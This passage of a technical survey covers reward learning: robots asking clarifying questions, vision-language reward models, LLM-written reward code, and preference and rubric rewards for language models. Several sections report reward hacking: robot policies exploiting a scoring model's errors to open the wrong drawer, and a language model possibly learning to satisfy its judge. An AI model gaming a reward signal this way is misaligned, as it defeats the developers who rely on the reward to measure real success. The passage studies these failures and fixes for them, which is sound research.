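4. Say which features are unclear, using a fixed template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and request new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Learn the reward from the old and new demonstrations together, with different attention levels for each.

Suppose the distance to the laptop ranges from 10 to 50 centimetres, and simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop are eight times as likely to produce this much variation as those who attended to it. If ignoring and attending were equally likely at first, the probability that the person ignored the laptop is now 8/9. They may or may not care about it, so the robot asks.

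Asking about every feature that varies would waste the person's time, since features that rarely matter, such as the distance to a fork, will usually vary too. Before step 3, a language model (GPT-5.2) therefore removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. This filter would also remove features that matter only because of an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from an heirloom fork.

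In step 5, the initial demonstrations get a low β for the laptop and a high β for everything else, and the new ones get the reverse. Without this change, a person who concentrates on the laptop and lets the cup tilt a little would seem to show that tilting doesn't matter.

### What asking achieved

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. Simulated demonstrators gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then up to five more. The method recovered the true reward faster than a version that asked about randomly chosen features, and came close to one that knew which features the demonstrators had neglected. The exception was height above the table, where paths chosen for the other features already did well. The advantage generally remained when the researchers added four irrelevant objects.

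In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people each gave demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for a demonstration without comment, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where the worst and best paths differ by 1.

| What the robot did | Change in reward |
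|---|---|
| Asked for a demonstration without comment | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour, then asked | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature, then asked | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, and most of it comes from the weighting in step 5. When Merker and colleagues left out the weights, naming the feature gave −0.017, no better than the other requests. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that using the weights is justified only if the robot has named the feature, because otherwise it can't tell what the person was attending to. This is a fair defence, and it means the question helps mainly by changing how the robot interprets the answer, not by producing better demonstrations.

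The demonstrations did change, though not always helpfully. Participants who heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop let the other features vary more, as the method assumes. But the robot's question was itself vague, and participants interpreted it in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer to the laptop than before, and others moved the arm as far away as possible.

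The study also does not test whether the robot asks about the right feature, because the researchers chose the feature it named and always chose correctly.

### Guessing or asking

Masked IRL requires no further input from the person, but nearly a quarter of its clarifications were wrong. It doesn't flag these errors, so the wrong commands go into the training data and the mistake shows up only when the arm moves. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying requires new demonstrations. In the study, participants gave three for each feature, at about 17 seconds each. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their reported workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour first, and two preferred no guidance.

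A person can correct a robot's wrong guess afterwards if it did no harm. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system in which the user watches the robot's planned movement and says something like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the list of features. It can add the distance to the laptop, broaden this to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant bowl. New demonstrations then set the features' weights. In simulated tasks where the objects changed between corrections, the system learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while methods limited to one kind of edit got worse as corrections accumulated. But the system ignores how strongly the user feels, so "stay even further away" adds nothing if the distance is already on the list.

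Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this trade-off into a rule. The agent should ask only if

expected reward after the answer − cost of the question > expected reward of acting now.

The earlier coffee example, in which the user cared about the laptop, the person or the table, shows how the rule works. After the demonstration alone, the robot's better path had an expected return of 1.22. If the robot knew which of the three the user meant, it could always choose a path with a return of 2, so a question that settles the matter raises the expected return by 0.78. After "Mind the electronics", the expected return without asking was 1.77, so the same question adds only 0.23. If the burden of being asked is equivalent to losing 0.5 of return, the robot should ask in the first case and act without asking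 in the second.

Their system, REVOIR, estimates these values with a language model. The model proposes what the user might want, simulates answers to several possible questions and scores the action that would follow each answer. They tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a system that always asked. Asking more questions is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to use the answers well.

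The rule changes when the user can easily correct a finished answer. Acting then produces information too, so a question often adds nothing. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, only REVOIR needed fewer total clarifications (questions plus corrections) when users could correct it. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at higher reasoning settings. Language models played the users in both tests, so the researchers chose the size of the penalty for annoying a person.

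A robot may also need to know whether words would help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system in which a robot imagines the results of several possible actions and keeps those that plausibly fit the instruction. It acts if one remains and asks if several do. If none remains, it requests physical help, because an answer in words would not give it a skill it lacks. They set the cut-off using labelled examples, so that the right options stay on the list at least 85% of the time. For example, a robot told to "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" can't tell from a picture of the table which hole is meant, but it can ask. On ambiguous instructions, asking raised the success rate by 15% over a version that trusted the language model's choice.

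Questions also become less useful as the work proceeds. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks for software and office agents and supplied it later at fixed points. On the benchmark with the clearest effect, agents that learned the missing goal after 10% of the work had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, against 0.40 for agents that never learned it. Learning the goal after 70% of the work no longer helped. A missing data source was useful for longer, up to about halfway, but supplying it at 90% gave worse results (0.25) than never supplying it (0.33).

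When the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that did ask first asked, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, which is too late to ask about a missing goal. A robot arm would make the same mistake if it asked about the laptop after moving the mug over it. Newer models may behave differently.

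### Limits of the experiments

The scenes in Masked IRL were small, and its vague commands could refer to only three things, so GPT-5 had few interpretations to choose from. A crowded kitchen would allow many more, and one path could easily pass farther from a dozen objects than the shortest path does.

People also had to list the variables. Both methods need a measured position for every object that might matter, and Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying also needs a formula for each feature. The system that edits its feature list from spoken corrections partly removes this requirement, because a language model writes the code for each new feature. But it still needs information about which objects are present and what their properties are.

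The language models' prompts contained hints written for the test scene. GPT-5's prompt included guidance on interpreting "Stay away" when the arm passes high above the table and over the laptop, and GPT-4o's prompt gave the directions of the gripper's axes. Without new hints, the 76.4% might not hold in a new scene.

Hwang and colleagues used a script to make commands with known meanings vague by removing one phrase from each, so every command had exactly one missing piece and one right answer. They avoided preferences with several features because removing several phrases at once produced sentences that nobody would say. People can also be vague in other ways, such as by saying "Careful!", which names neither an object nor a relation, or by changing their mind when they see what the robot does.

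## Rewards from pretrained language and vision models

Bahdanau and colleagues' reward model needed about 130 examples per instruction, partly because it had to learn the meanings of words like "red" and "above" from scratch. A *vision-language model*, trained on enormous numbers of images and sentences, already connects the word "drawer" with pictures of drawers. A robot's trainers can therefore use one to score how well a video matches an instruction, or they can have a language model write the reward function as code. Either way, most of the language understanding comes from pretraining. The better systems still learn from recorded behaviour, but only to learn what success looks like.

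### Scoring a video against an instruction

The simplest approach uses a pretrained model without further training. CLIP, an image-and-text model, scores how well an image matches a sentence, and that score can serve as a reward. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* on two-step tasks in simulated homes, comparing the final image of each attempt with the instruction. Agents trained on this reward completed at most 3% of the tasks, compared with 75.3% for agents trained on the simulator's own success signal. This is probably because an image showing a cup and a sink resembles "put the cup in the sink" whether or not the cup has moved.

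Newer models can answer questions about a video, such as whether the robot has finished. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that scores from a model without further training reflect general associations between words and images and are not calibrated measures of progress. Several groups have therefore trained vision-language models further on robot recordings with known outcomes.

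### RoboReward

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, started from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, each with an instruction. Nearly all of these are successes, so a model trained on them alone could do well by calling everything a success. Lee and colleagues built the missing failures from the successes:

1. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in the collection and gave each the top score, 5.
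2. They kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video is a partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure at "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote these alternatives.
3. They kept the instruction and cut the video off early, which gives an unfinished attempt.
4. A vision-language model checked the new examples, and they discarded any whose score did not fit the scoring guide.
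5. They added RoboArena, a set of real attempts by robot policies, good and bad, that people had scored.

A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress that breaks a major requirement, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose five levels after a test in simulation, where policies learned faster from a model trained to predict progress than from one trained to predict success or failure.

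They used 45,072 such examples to train two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to output the score. They then compared 22 models by the average distance between the predicted and correct scores on 2,831 held-out examples, each checked by a person.

| Model | Average error, all tests | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
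| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, before this training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, built for robots | 0.91 | 1.00 |

No model did well on every task. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one robot dataset and 1.37 on another, and the best model overall, RoboReward 8B, had an error of 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

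The overall ranking somewhat overstates RoboReward's performance, because most of the test examples come from the same relabelling process as its training data. On RoboArena, where the failures are real and people gave the scores, the extra training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's error by 0.08, compared with 0.23 overall. The smaller model did as well there when Lee and colleagues left out all the manufactured failures (0.80 against 0.81). Those failures helped on the wider benchmark, where leaving them out raised the error from 0.85 to 1.45, but there is little evidence that they help a model recognise real robot failures.

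The more important test is whether a robot can learn from the scores. Lee and colleagues started with a robot arm whose policy had been cloned from demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to improve the arm's performance, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The cloned policy, which generates movements by refining random noise, stays unchanged, and the method learns which noise leads to better movements.

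| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. The rise from 1 success to 10 on the first task is too large to be luck. Human rewards still led to 5 more successes on the first task and 2 more on the second. The size of this gap is uncertain with so few trials, but some gap is expected because the model often misjudges attempts by a point.

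### Robometer

Robot laboratories produce many real failures but mostly can't use them because they are hard to label, so manufactured failures serve as a substitute. If a robot drops a marker on the way to the pen holder, it is hard to say how much progress each frame represents, but anyone can see that a successful attempt was better. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built their training around such comparisons. Their dataset has more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

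Robometer, which also starts from Qwen3-VL, learns to make three predictions, and training minimises the sum of the three errors:

- *Progress.* In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t has the label t/T. With 8 frames the labels are 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1.
- *Success.* The last frame of a successful demonstration has the label 1 and the earlier frames 0.
- *Preference.* Given two videos and an instruction, the model predicts which video carries out the instruction better.

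The pairs for the third prediction need no new human labels. Some compare a success with a failure on the same instruction. Others compare a video of the right task with a video of another task, whose progress label is 0 throughout. The rest compare a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The progress label t/T tracks elapsed time, so without the backwards copies a model could learn that later frames are always better. Even with these copies, the label is crude, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a robot that is searching or carefully aligning a part makes no visible progress for a while and then a lot at once.

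Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 recordings from three institutions that no competing model had trained on. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is chance. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31, adding the comparisons raised the result to 0.54, and adding the real failures raised it to 0.64. RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.50.

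On a real robot arm, Liang and colleagues started from π0, a general-purpose policy trained by imitation, and used the same noise-steering method as Lee and colleagues. In 45 minutes of practice, Robometer's rewards raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, and RoboReward's raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's left it at 20%. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object. They used the smaller RoboReward model, not the one Lee and colleagues had used on a robot, so the margin may overstate the difference between the two methods.

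### Imitation first, rewards second

In both robot experiments, most of the robot's ability came from π0 and its successor π0.5, which are pretrained *vision-language-action models*. These models take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Their developers train them by behaviour cloning on large collections of demonstrations paired with instructions, so they need no reward. This approach is the main rival to IRL and is currently the usual starting point in robotics. The remaining role for a learned reward is to improve the cloned policy, which still often fails at tasks that need precision.

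The benefit of adding a reward varies a great deal. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained their own scoring model on 24 datasets, also using position in a successful video as the label for progress. They then refined π0.5 with reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that the scoring model had not seen, which raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%. Under the same procedure, Robometer's rewards gave 57.4% and RoboReward's gave 53.4%, slightly worse than without refinement. The simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, so even a perfect reward model could have added only about five points. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per method, and each policy's score varied by 1 to 3 points between evaluation runs, so the ranking of the methods is not reliable.

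Their results on physical robots are more striking and came without reinforcement learning. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by the cloned policy, scored sampled frames, and trained the policy again by cloning. They included the best attempts in the training data several times, cut off the middling ones shortly after their peak score, and left out the worst.

| Task (success in 60 trials, %) | Cloned policy | Retrained on scores from untrained Qwen3-VL | Retrained on scores from Wu and colleagues' model |
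|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The untrained model gave the best result on the tissue task but made the policy worse on two others, so a user could not predict its effect without some ground truth. The trained model helped on all four tasks. The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of having a person watch the 60 videos and pick the good ones, which could be done in about an hour. A scoring model saves much labour only when there are thousands of attempts to score, as in reinforcement learning, where its mistakes also do the most damage.

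### Training that exploits a scoring model's mistakes

*VLAW* (2026), which uses Qwen3-VL to label robot attempts, reports that the model scored too many failures as successes (false positives) when asked a plain yes-or-no question. *VLAW* therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts that people had labelled.

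A few false positives from a reward model do more harm in reinforcement learning than in scoring a fixed set of videos, because the agent repeats whatever earns reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows this on a simulated nut-assembly task, where the reward from a vision-language model rose during training but the agent never completed the assembly.

Checking the true success rate would reveal that failure, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that this check misses. In simulation, a robot had to open the middle of several drawers. The researchers started from a cloned policy that opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer in 14.1%. They then refined it with different rewards and measured the outcomes from the simulator's record of which drawer had moved.

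| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with either scoring model made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, while training on the true signal did not. Success rose under every reward, so a developer who tracked only success would have missed the problem. The effect appeared in all five training runs with Robometer. It carried over to a physical robot arm, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the true signal.

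The explanation uses a formula close to the maximum-entropy model. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving far from where it started. The ideal result of such training makes each trajectory τ more or less common according to its reward:

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) · exp(k · r(τ))

Here k is larger when the penalty is weaker. For small k, an outcome type becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all the attempts it can replace. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all attempts. The remaining failures, in which the robot mostly achieves nothing, must therefore average about 0.18.

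If every attempt in a group earns its group's average reward and k = 2, the weights are 0.172 × e^1.28 = 0.62 for successes, 0.141 × e^1.22 = 0.48 for the wrong drawer, and 0.687 × e^0.36 = 0.98 for the rest. Dividing by their total gives 30%, 23% and 47%. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer attempts both grow, even though the model scores successes slightly higher. The value of k is chosen for illustration, but the result is close to the shares Luo and colleagues measured after training, about 27% successes and 25% wrong drawers.

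Robometer had looked trustworthy because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most failures are attempts that go nowhere, which are easy to score low. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, little better than chance.

This happened even though Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. Those videos came from other tasks across a vast dataset, and few would show the same action on a neighbouring object. Kondoh and colleagues had the same difficulty when choosing wrong instructions for their discriminator, and settled on ones moderately similar to the correct instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

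Luo and colleagues also turned the formula into a test to run before training. It involves labeling each attempt in one batch from the starting policy and comparing average scores. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy cube stood beside it. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. They predicted a problem only when the decoy stood in that position. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while in the two other arrangements they tried, wrong stacks fell to zero. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of them were made before training. The test required labels for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run, so a person could label them from video.

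The fix works only when training happens in a simulator. After each attempt, it resets every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-renders the images and scores them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with the true signal. The policies also worked on the real robot.

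A vision-language model can judge success with few false positives. ALVA, which Kim and colleagues built for simulated homes, gives the model the list of actions the agent took along with the pictures, and asks it to describe what changed at each step before scoring the attempt from 0 to 3. It gave full marks to fewer than 1% of failed attempts, but it recognised only about 64% of the successes. The agents it trained completed at most 57.8% of tasks, against 75.3% with the true signal. Describing an attempt also took about 25 seconds. ALVA used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now two years old, so the trade-off may be smaller with newer models.

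*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) presents a benchmark that examines how rephrasing an instruction can change the reward a vision-language model gives to the same trajectory. A reward function that takes the instruction as an input should return the same values for "open the middle drawer" and "pull out the drawer in the middle".

### Language models that write reward code

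A reward program can read a drawer's position directly from the simulator, which avoids the error of rewarding an image of the wrong drawer. In 2023, Language to Rewards showed that a language model could translate an instruction into such a program. Eureka, from the same year, added a loop in which a language model writes 16 candidate reward functions, reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best candidate based on the results. The loop runs five times.

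Eureka needs the environment's code, so that the reward program can refer to its variables, and a score for choosing among the finished policies. It turns a crude measure of success, such as whether the object reached its target, into a reward that is easier to learn from, so it does not address the case where no such measure exists.

In *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps a library of reward components, such as terms for distance and grip, and combines, revises or drops them from round to round. If a round makes the results worse, the system goes back to the previous library. On 17 simulated tasks, it beat earlier systems by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. However, it still selects rewards using a task score that somebody supplied.

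### GRACE: fitting reward code to demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, removed the score. Their system gets demonstrations and nothing else, and looks for a program that explains them, which makes it inverse reinforcement learning in the full sense. (Silvia Sapora also led the work on EvIL, which repaired learned rewards so that new agents could train on them.) Because nobody can adjust a program by small numerical steps as one adjusts a network, GRACE uses an evolutionary search:

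1. A language model receives a sample of states from expert demonstrations and writes a first set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. Recordings of an agent acting at random serve as the bad examples.
2. Each function gets a fitness score, which is high if it gives large values to expert states and small values to the others.
3. The search picks functions to revise, favouring the fitter ones.
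4. The language model receives the code of a chosen function, some states that it scored badly and the values it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
5. The fittest functions survive, and the search returns to step 3.
6. If needed, an agent trains on the best function for a while. Its attempts join the bad examples, and the search resumes.

The fitness is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over the other states,

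where D is the discriminator that LangGoalIRL also uses, with the program's output r in place of the network's.

Suppose the task is to go to the red ball, and the first draft of the reward function rewards standing next to any ball. An agent acting at random will sometimes stop beside a blue one, and that state will lower the draft's fitness. The language model is then given the code, the state and the undeserved reward, and can add a check for the colour. A discriminator network would have to learn the same correction from many examples. Step 6 has the same risk as AGILE, that some of the agent's attempts are successes with the wrong label. Sapora and colleagues used this step only for simulated walking robots, and revised the function only when it did badly on the new attempts.

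GRACE was tested on 20 kinds of task in BabyAI, a set of small simulated rooms with instructions, and was given no description of the environment. Eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for it to produce reward functions that scored every held-out expert state above every bad one. A single function that took the instruction as an input and covered all the tasks did the same. Agents were then trained on the learned rewards.

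| Task (success rate, %) | True reward | Adversarial imitation, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Pick up an object at a given place | 21 | 0 | 26 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79 | 20 | 35 |
| All tasks together | 95 | 31 | 92 |

GRACE's gain over adversarial imitation is large, but the two methods had different information. GRACE's programs read a table giving the type and colour of the object on each tile, while the adversarial method's reward model worked from images. The comparison with the true reward is fairer and more impressive, since GRACE nearly matched it on most tasks. The exception is one of the tasks that Sapora and colleagues invented so that they could not have appeared in the language model's training data. GRACE's reward led to less than half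 the success of the true reward on that task, even though it ranked the recorded states perfectly. Fu and colleagues also found with their networks that a reward can sort recordings correctly and still be a poor guide for an agent learning from scratch.

GRACE partly remedies that. When agents got stuck on the two-door task, Sapora and colleagues gave the language model whole expert trajectories with the reward at each step and asked it to rewrite the reward function so that the reward rose steadily along them. The agents then learned much faster.

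GRACE did about as well as adversarial methods with 200 demonstrations on three of four simulated walking robots, but worse on the humanoid (returns of about 5,800 to 5,900, against 6,500). Each of these tasks took around 2,000 language model calls. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's state, a very long list of numbers, is hard for a language model to reason about as text. In a third test, GRACE learned rewards for tasks in a phone's clock app, such as setting a timer, using programs that read the phone's structured description of the screen.

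### Can the reward be written after all?

A program that rewards an agent for following ordinary instructions has to interpret the language and needs a state to inspect. GRACE largely meets the first requirement, at least in small worlds. A language model can write the interpreter, and eight examples per task can correct it. This correction can work for relations like "between", whose definition people had to choose arbitrarily, because the demonstrations show which definition the expert uses.

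The second requirement is still hard to meet. GRACE's successes depend on an object table or a screen description, and Sapora and colleagues name high-dimensional inputs such as camera images as the method's main limitation. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about reward code in general. In a real kitchen the relevant variables are noisy, incomplete or missing, and a program cannot check a cup's position if it has not been measured.

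One way round this is to write the reward where the state is available and learn to predict it where it isn't. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to rank pairs of situations as hand-written reward functions from 24 simulated tasks do, using only camera images and a description of the goal. When the true rewards of two situations differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range, the network ordered them correctly more than 80% of the time. It also generalised to some new settings, including real ones. The method extends hand-written rewards to more situations, but someone still has to write them first.

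Vision-language models avoid both requirements, but they make errors like the wrong drawer. Because they score a whole video, they can in principle judge instructions that depend on what happened earlier, such as "go back to the room you started in", which neither a network like Krack's nor most reward code can do. Current models do this badly over long tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks look nearly the same, so a model that receives only the last few seconds of video cannot tell how many objects the robot has already moved.

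## Open-ended instructions to language models

Asking a chat assistant to "write a clear summary" of an article poses the same kind of problem as sending a robot to the fruit bowl. The request comes with no score, so the assistant's trainers need a reward r(answer | instruction) that works for requests that did not appear in training.

Reinforcement learning is easier in some ways when the environment is text, because the trainers know the transition function exactly and the model can practise without breaking anything. The text also contains its own history, so the reward can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. But it is hard to write a reward function for an instruction such as "write a clear summary", because nobody has a program that tests for clarity, and a summary that is clear to a doctor may not be clear to a child.

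### Choosing between two answers

Picking the better of two summaries is easier than writing an ideal one, and Sun and van der Schaar note that collecting ideal answers on a large scale is prohibitively expensive. Trainers therefore often ask people for choices and assume that these follow the *Bradley–Terry model*. For an instruction x and two answers A and B,

P(the person picks A) = exp(r(A | x)) / [exp(r(A | x)) + exp(r(B | x))].

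If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the person picks A with probability e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 0.73. Similar models rank game-playing agents from people's comparisons.

OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how to get from such choices to a trained assistant, using posts from the website Reddit:

1. Train a language model to copy human-written summaries, which is behaviour cloning.
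2. Generate several summaries of a post and have a person choose the better of two.
3. Train a reward model on the choices, by maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula written in terms of the difference.
4. Freeze the reward model and run reinforcement learning on its scores, with a penalty for moving far from the model in step 1.

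According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), human judges preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. A model that perfectly imitated the reference writers would have been preferred about half the time, so training on human comparisons improved the summaries beyond what behavioral cloning alone could achieve.

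Sun and van der Schaar count this as IRL because the trainers infer a hidden objective from what people do. The Bradley–Terry formula is Jeon and colleagues' choice rule with β = 1 and two options, so Z has two terms instead of one for every possible trajectory.

A demonstration is supposed to show good behaviour, while a person comparing two summaries may dislike both. One comparison usually provides less information than one demonstration, but it does not require anyone to write well, and the resulting reward can favour answers better than any that people wrote. Comparisons also leave the reward ambiguous, because adding the same number to the reward of every answer to one request changes no choice. Scores for different requests are therefore not comparable.

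Trainers can skip the reward model. With the penalty in step 4, the best policy for a given reward satisfies p_new ∝ p_old · exp(k · r), the formula used earlier to explain why the robot opened the wrong drawer. So the difference in reward between two answers is the difference in how much training raised their log-probabilities, divided by k. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the choices.

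### Recovering a reward from good answers

Some trainers have good example answers but no comparisons. Cloning uses the examples directly. To learn a reward from them instead, Sun and van der Schaar describe training a discriminator D to tell the examples from the model's own answers, and using

r(answer | x) = log D − log(1 − D).

If experts give a certain answer four times as often as the model does, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Once the model gives that answer as often as the experts do, the reward is 0.

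*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) compares a model's answers before and after behavior cloning. Both sets come from the same model, which is meant to keep the discriminator from relying on writing style. The method then uses the resulting reward to pick the best of several answers, without training the model any further.

Locke Cai and two colleagues did train the model on such a reward, in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic receives that answer and the expert's, and either identifies which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward of 1 for a correct choice, the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's, and both earn a partial reward for a tie.

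The pairs matter because a critic that judges one answer at a time is left guessing once the policy gets close to the expert, which makes training unstable. Cai and colleagues also store all past answers and keep training the critic on them so it does not forget old mistakes.

The experiments tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The third task is writing poems on request. No program can check the result, so GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's.

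| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters (accuracy, %) | DeepMath, 7 billion (accuracy, %) | Poetry, 7 billion (win rate against the expert, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Cloning the expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

Inferring the reward instead of using a checker lowered scores by about 3 points on Countdown, where anyone can check an answer by doing the sum, and by almost 9 points on DeepMath, where judging an answer often means solving the problem. On DeepMath, RARO still beat the best other method without a checker, which reached 49.3%. The poetry result is weaker evidence, because no person rated the poems and even the trained model lost three comparisons in four. But it does show that the learned reward was useful on the kind of task the method is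 meant for.

### Rewards from written criteria

A person's choice between two summaries does not reveal the reason for it. A *rubric* does, because it is a list of criteria for one particular request, each with a weight. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used

r(answer | x) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

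One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

- two essential ones (weight 1.0 each), for applying the formula and recommending about 150;
- three important ones (0.7 each), for explaining the partial dose, for showing the calculation and then noting the lower dose, and for using the patient's data;
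- an optional one (0.3), for interpreting a blood measurement;
- a "pitfall" (0.9), for avoiding the risk of overcorrection.

Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data, interprets the measurement and then recommends all 780 units. The dose is five times too high, but the answer still earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 out of 5.3 points, or 0.38, for the correct parts.

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, usually from a reference answer, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter model. In their best version, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up the criteria's weights. They tested the model on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

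| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloning expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised its baseline score by about 8 points, and giving it both raised the score by 12. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each request.

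However, HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the model could have learned to satisfy that judge. Gunjal and colleagues also report relative gains of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. These gains are smaller, but learning to satisfy the judge is less likely to explain them.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

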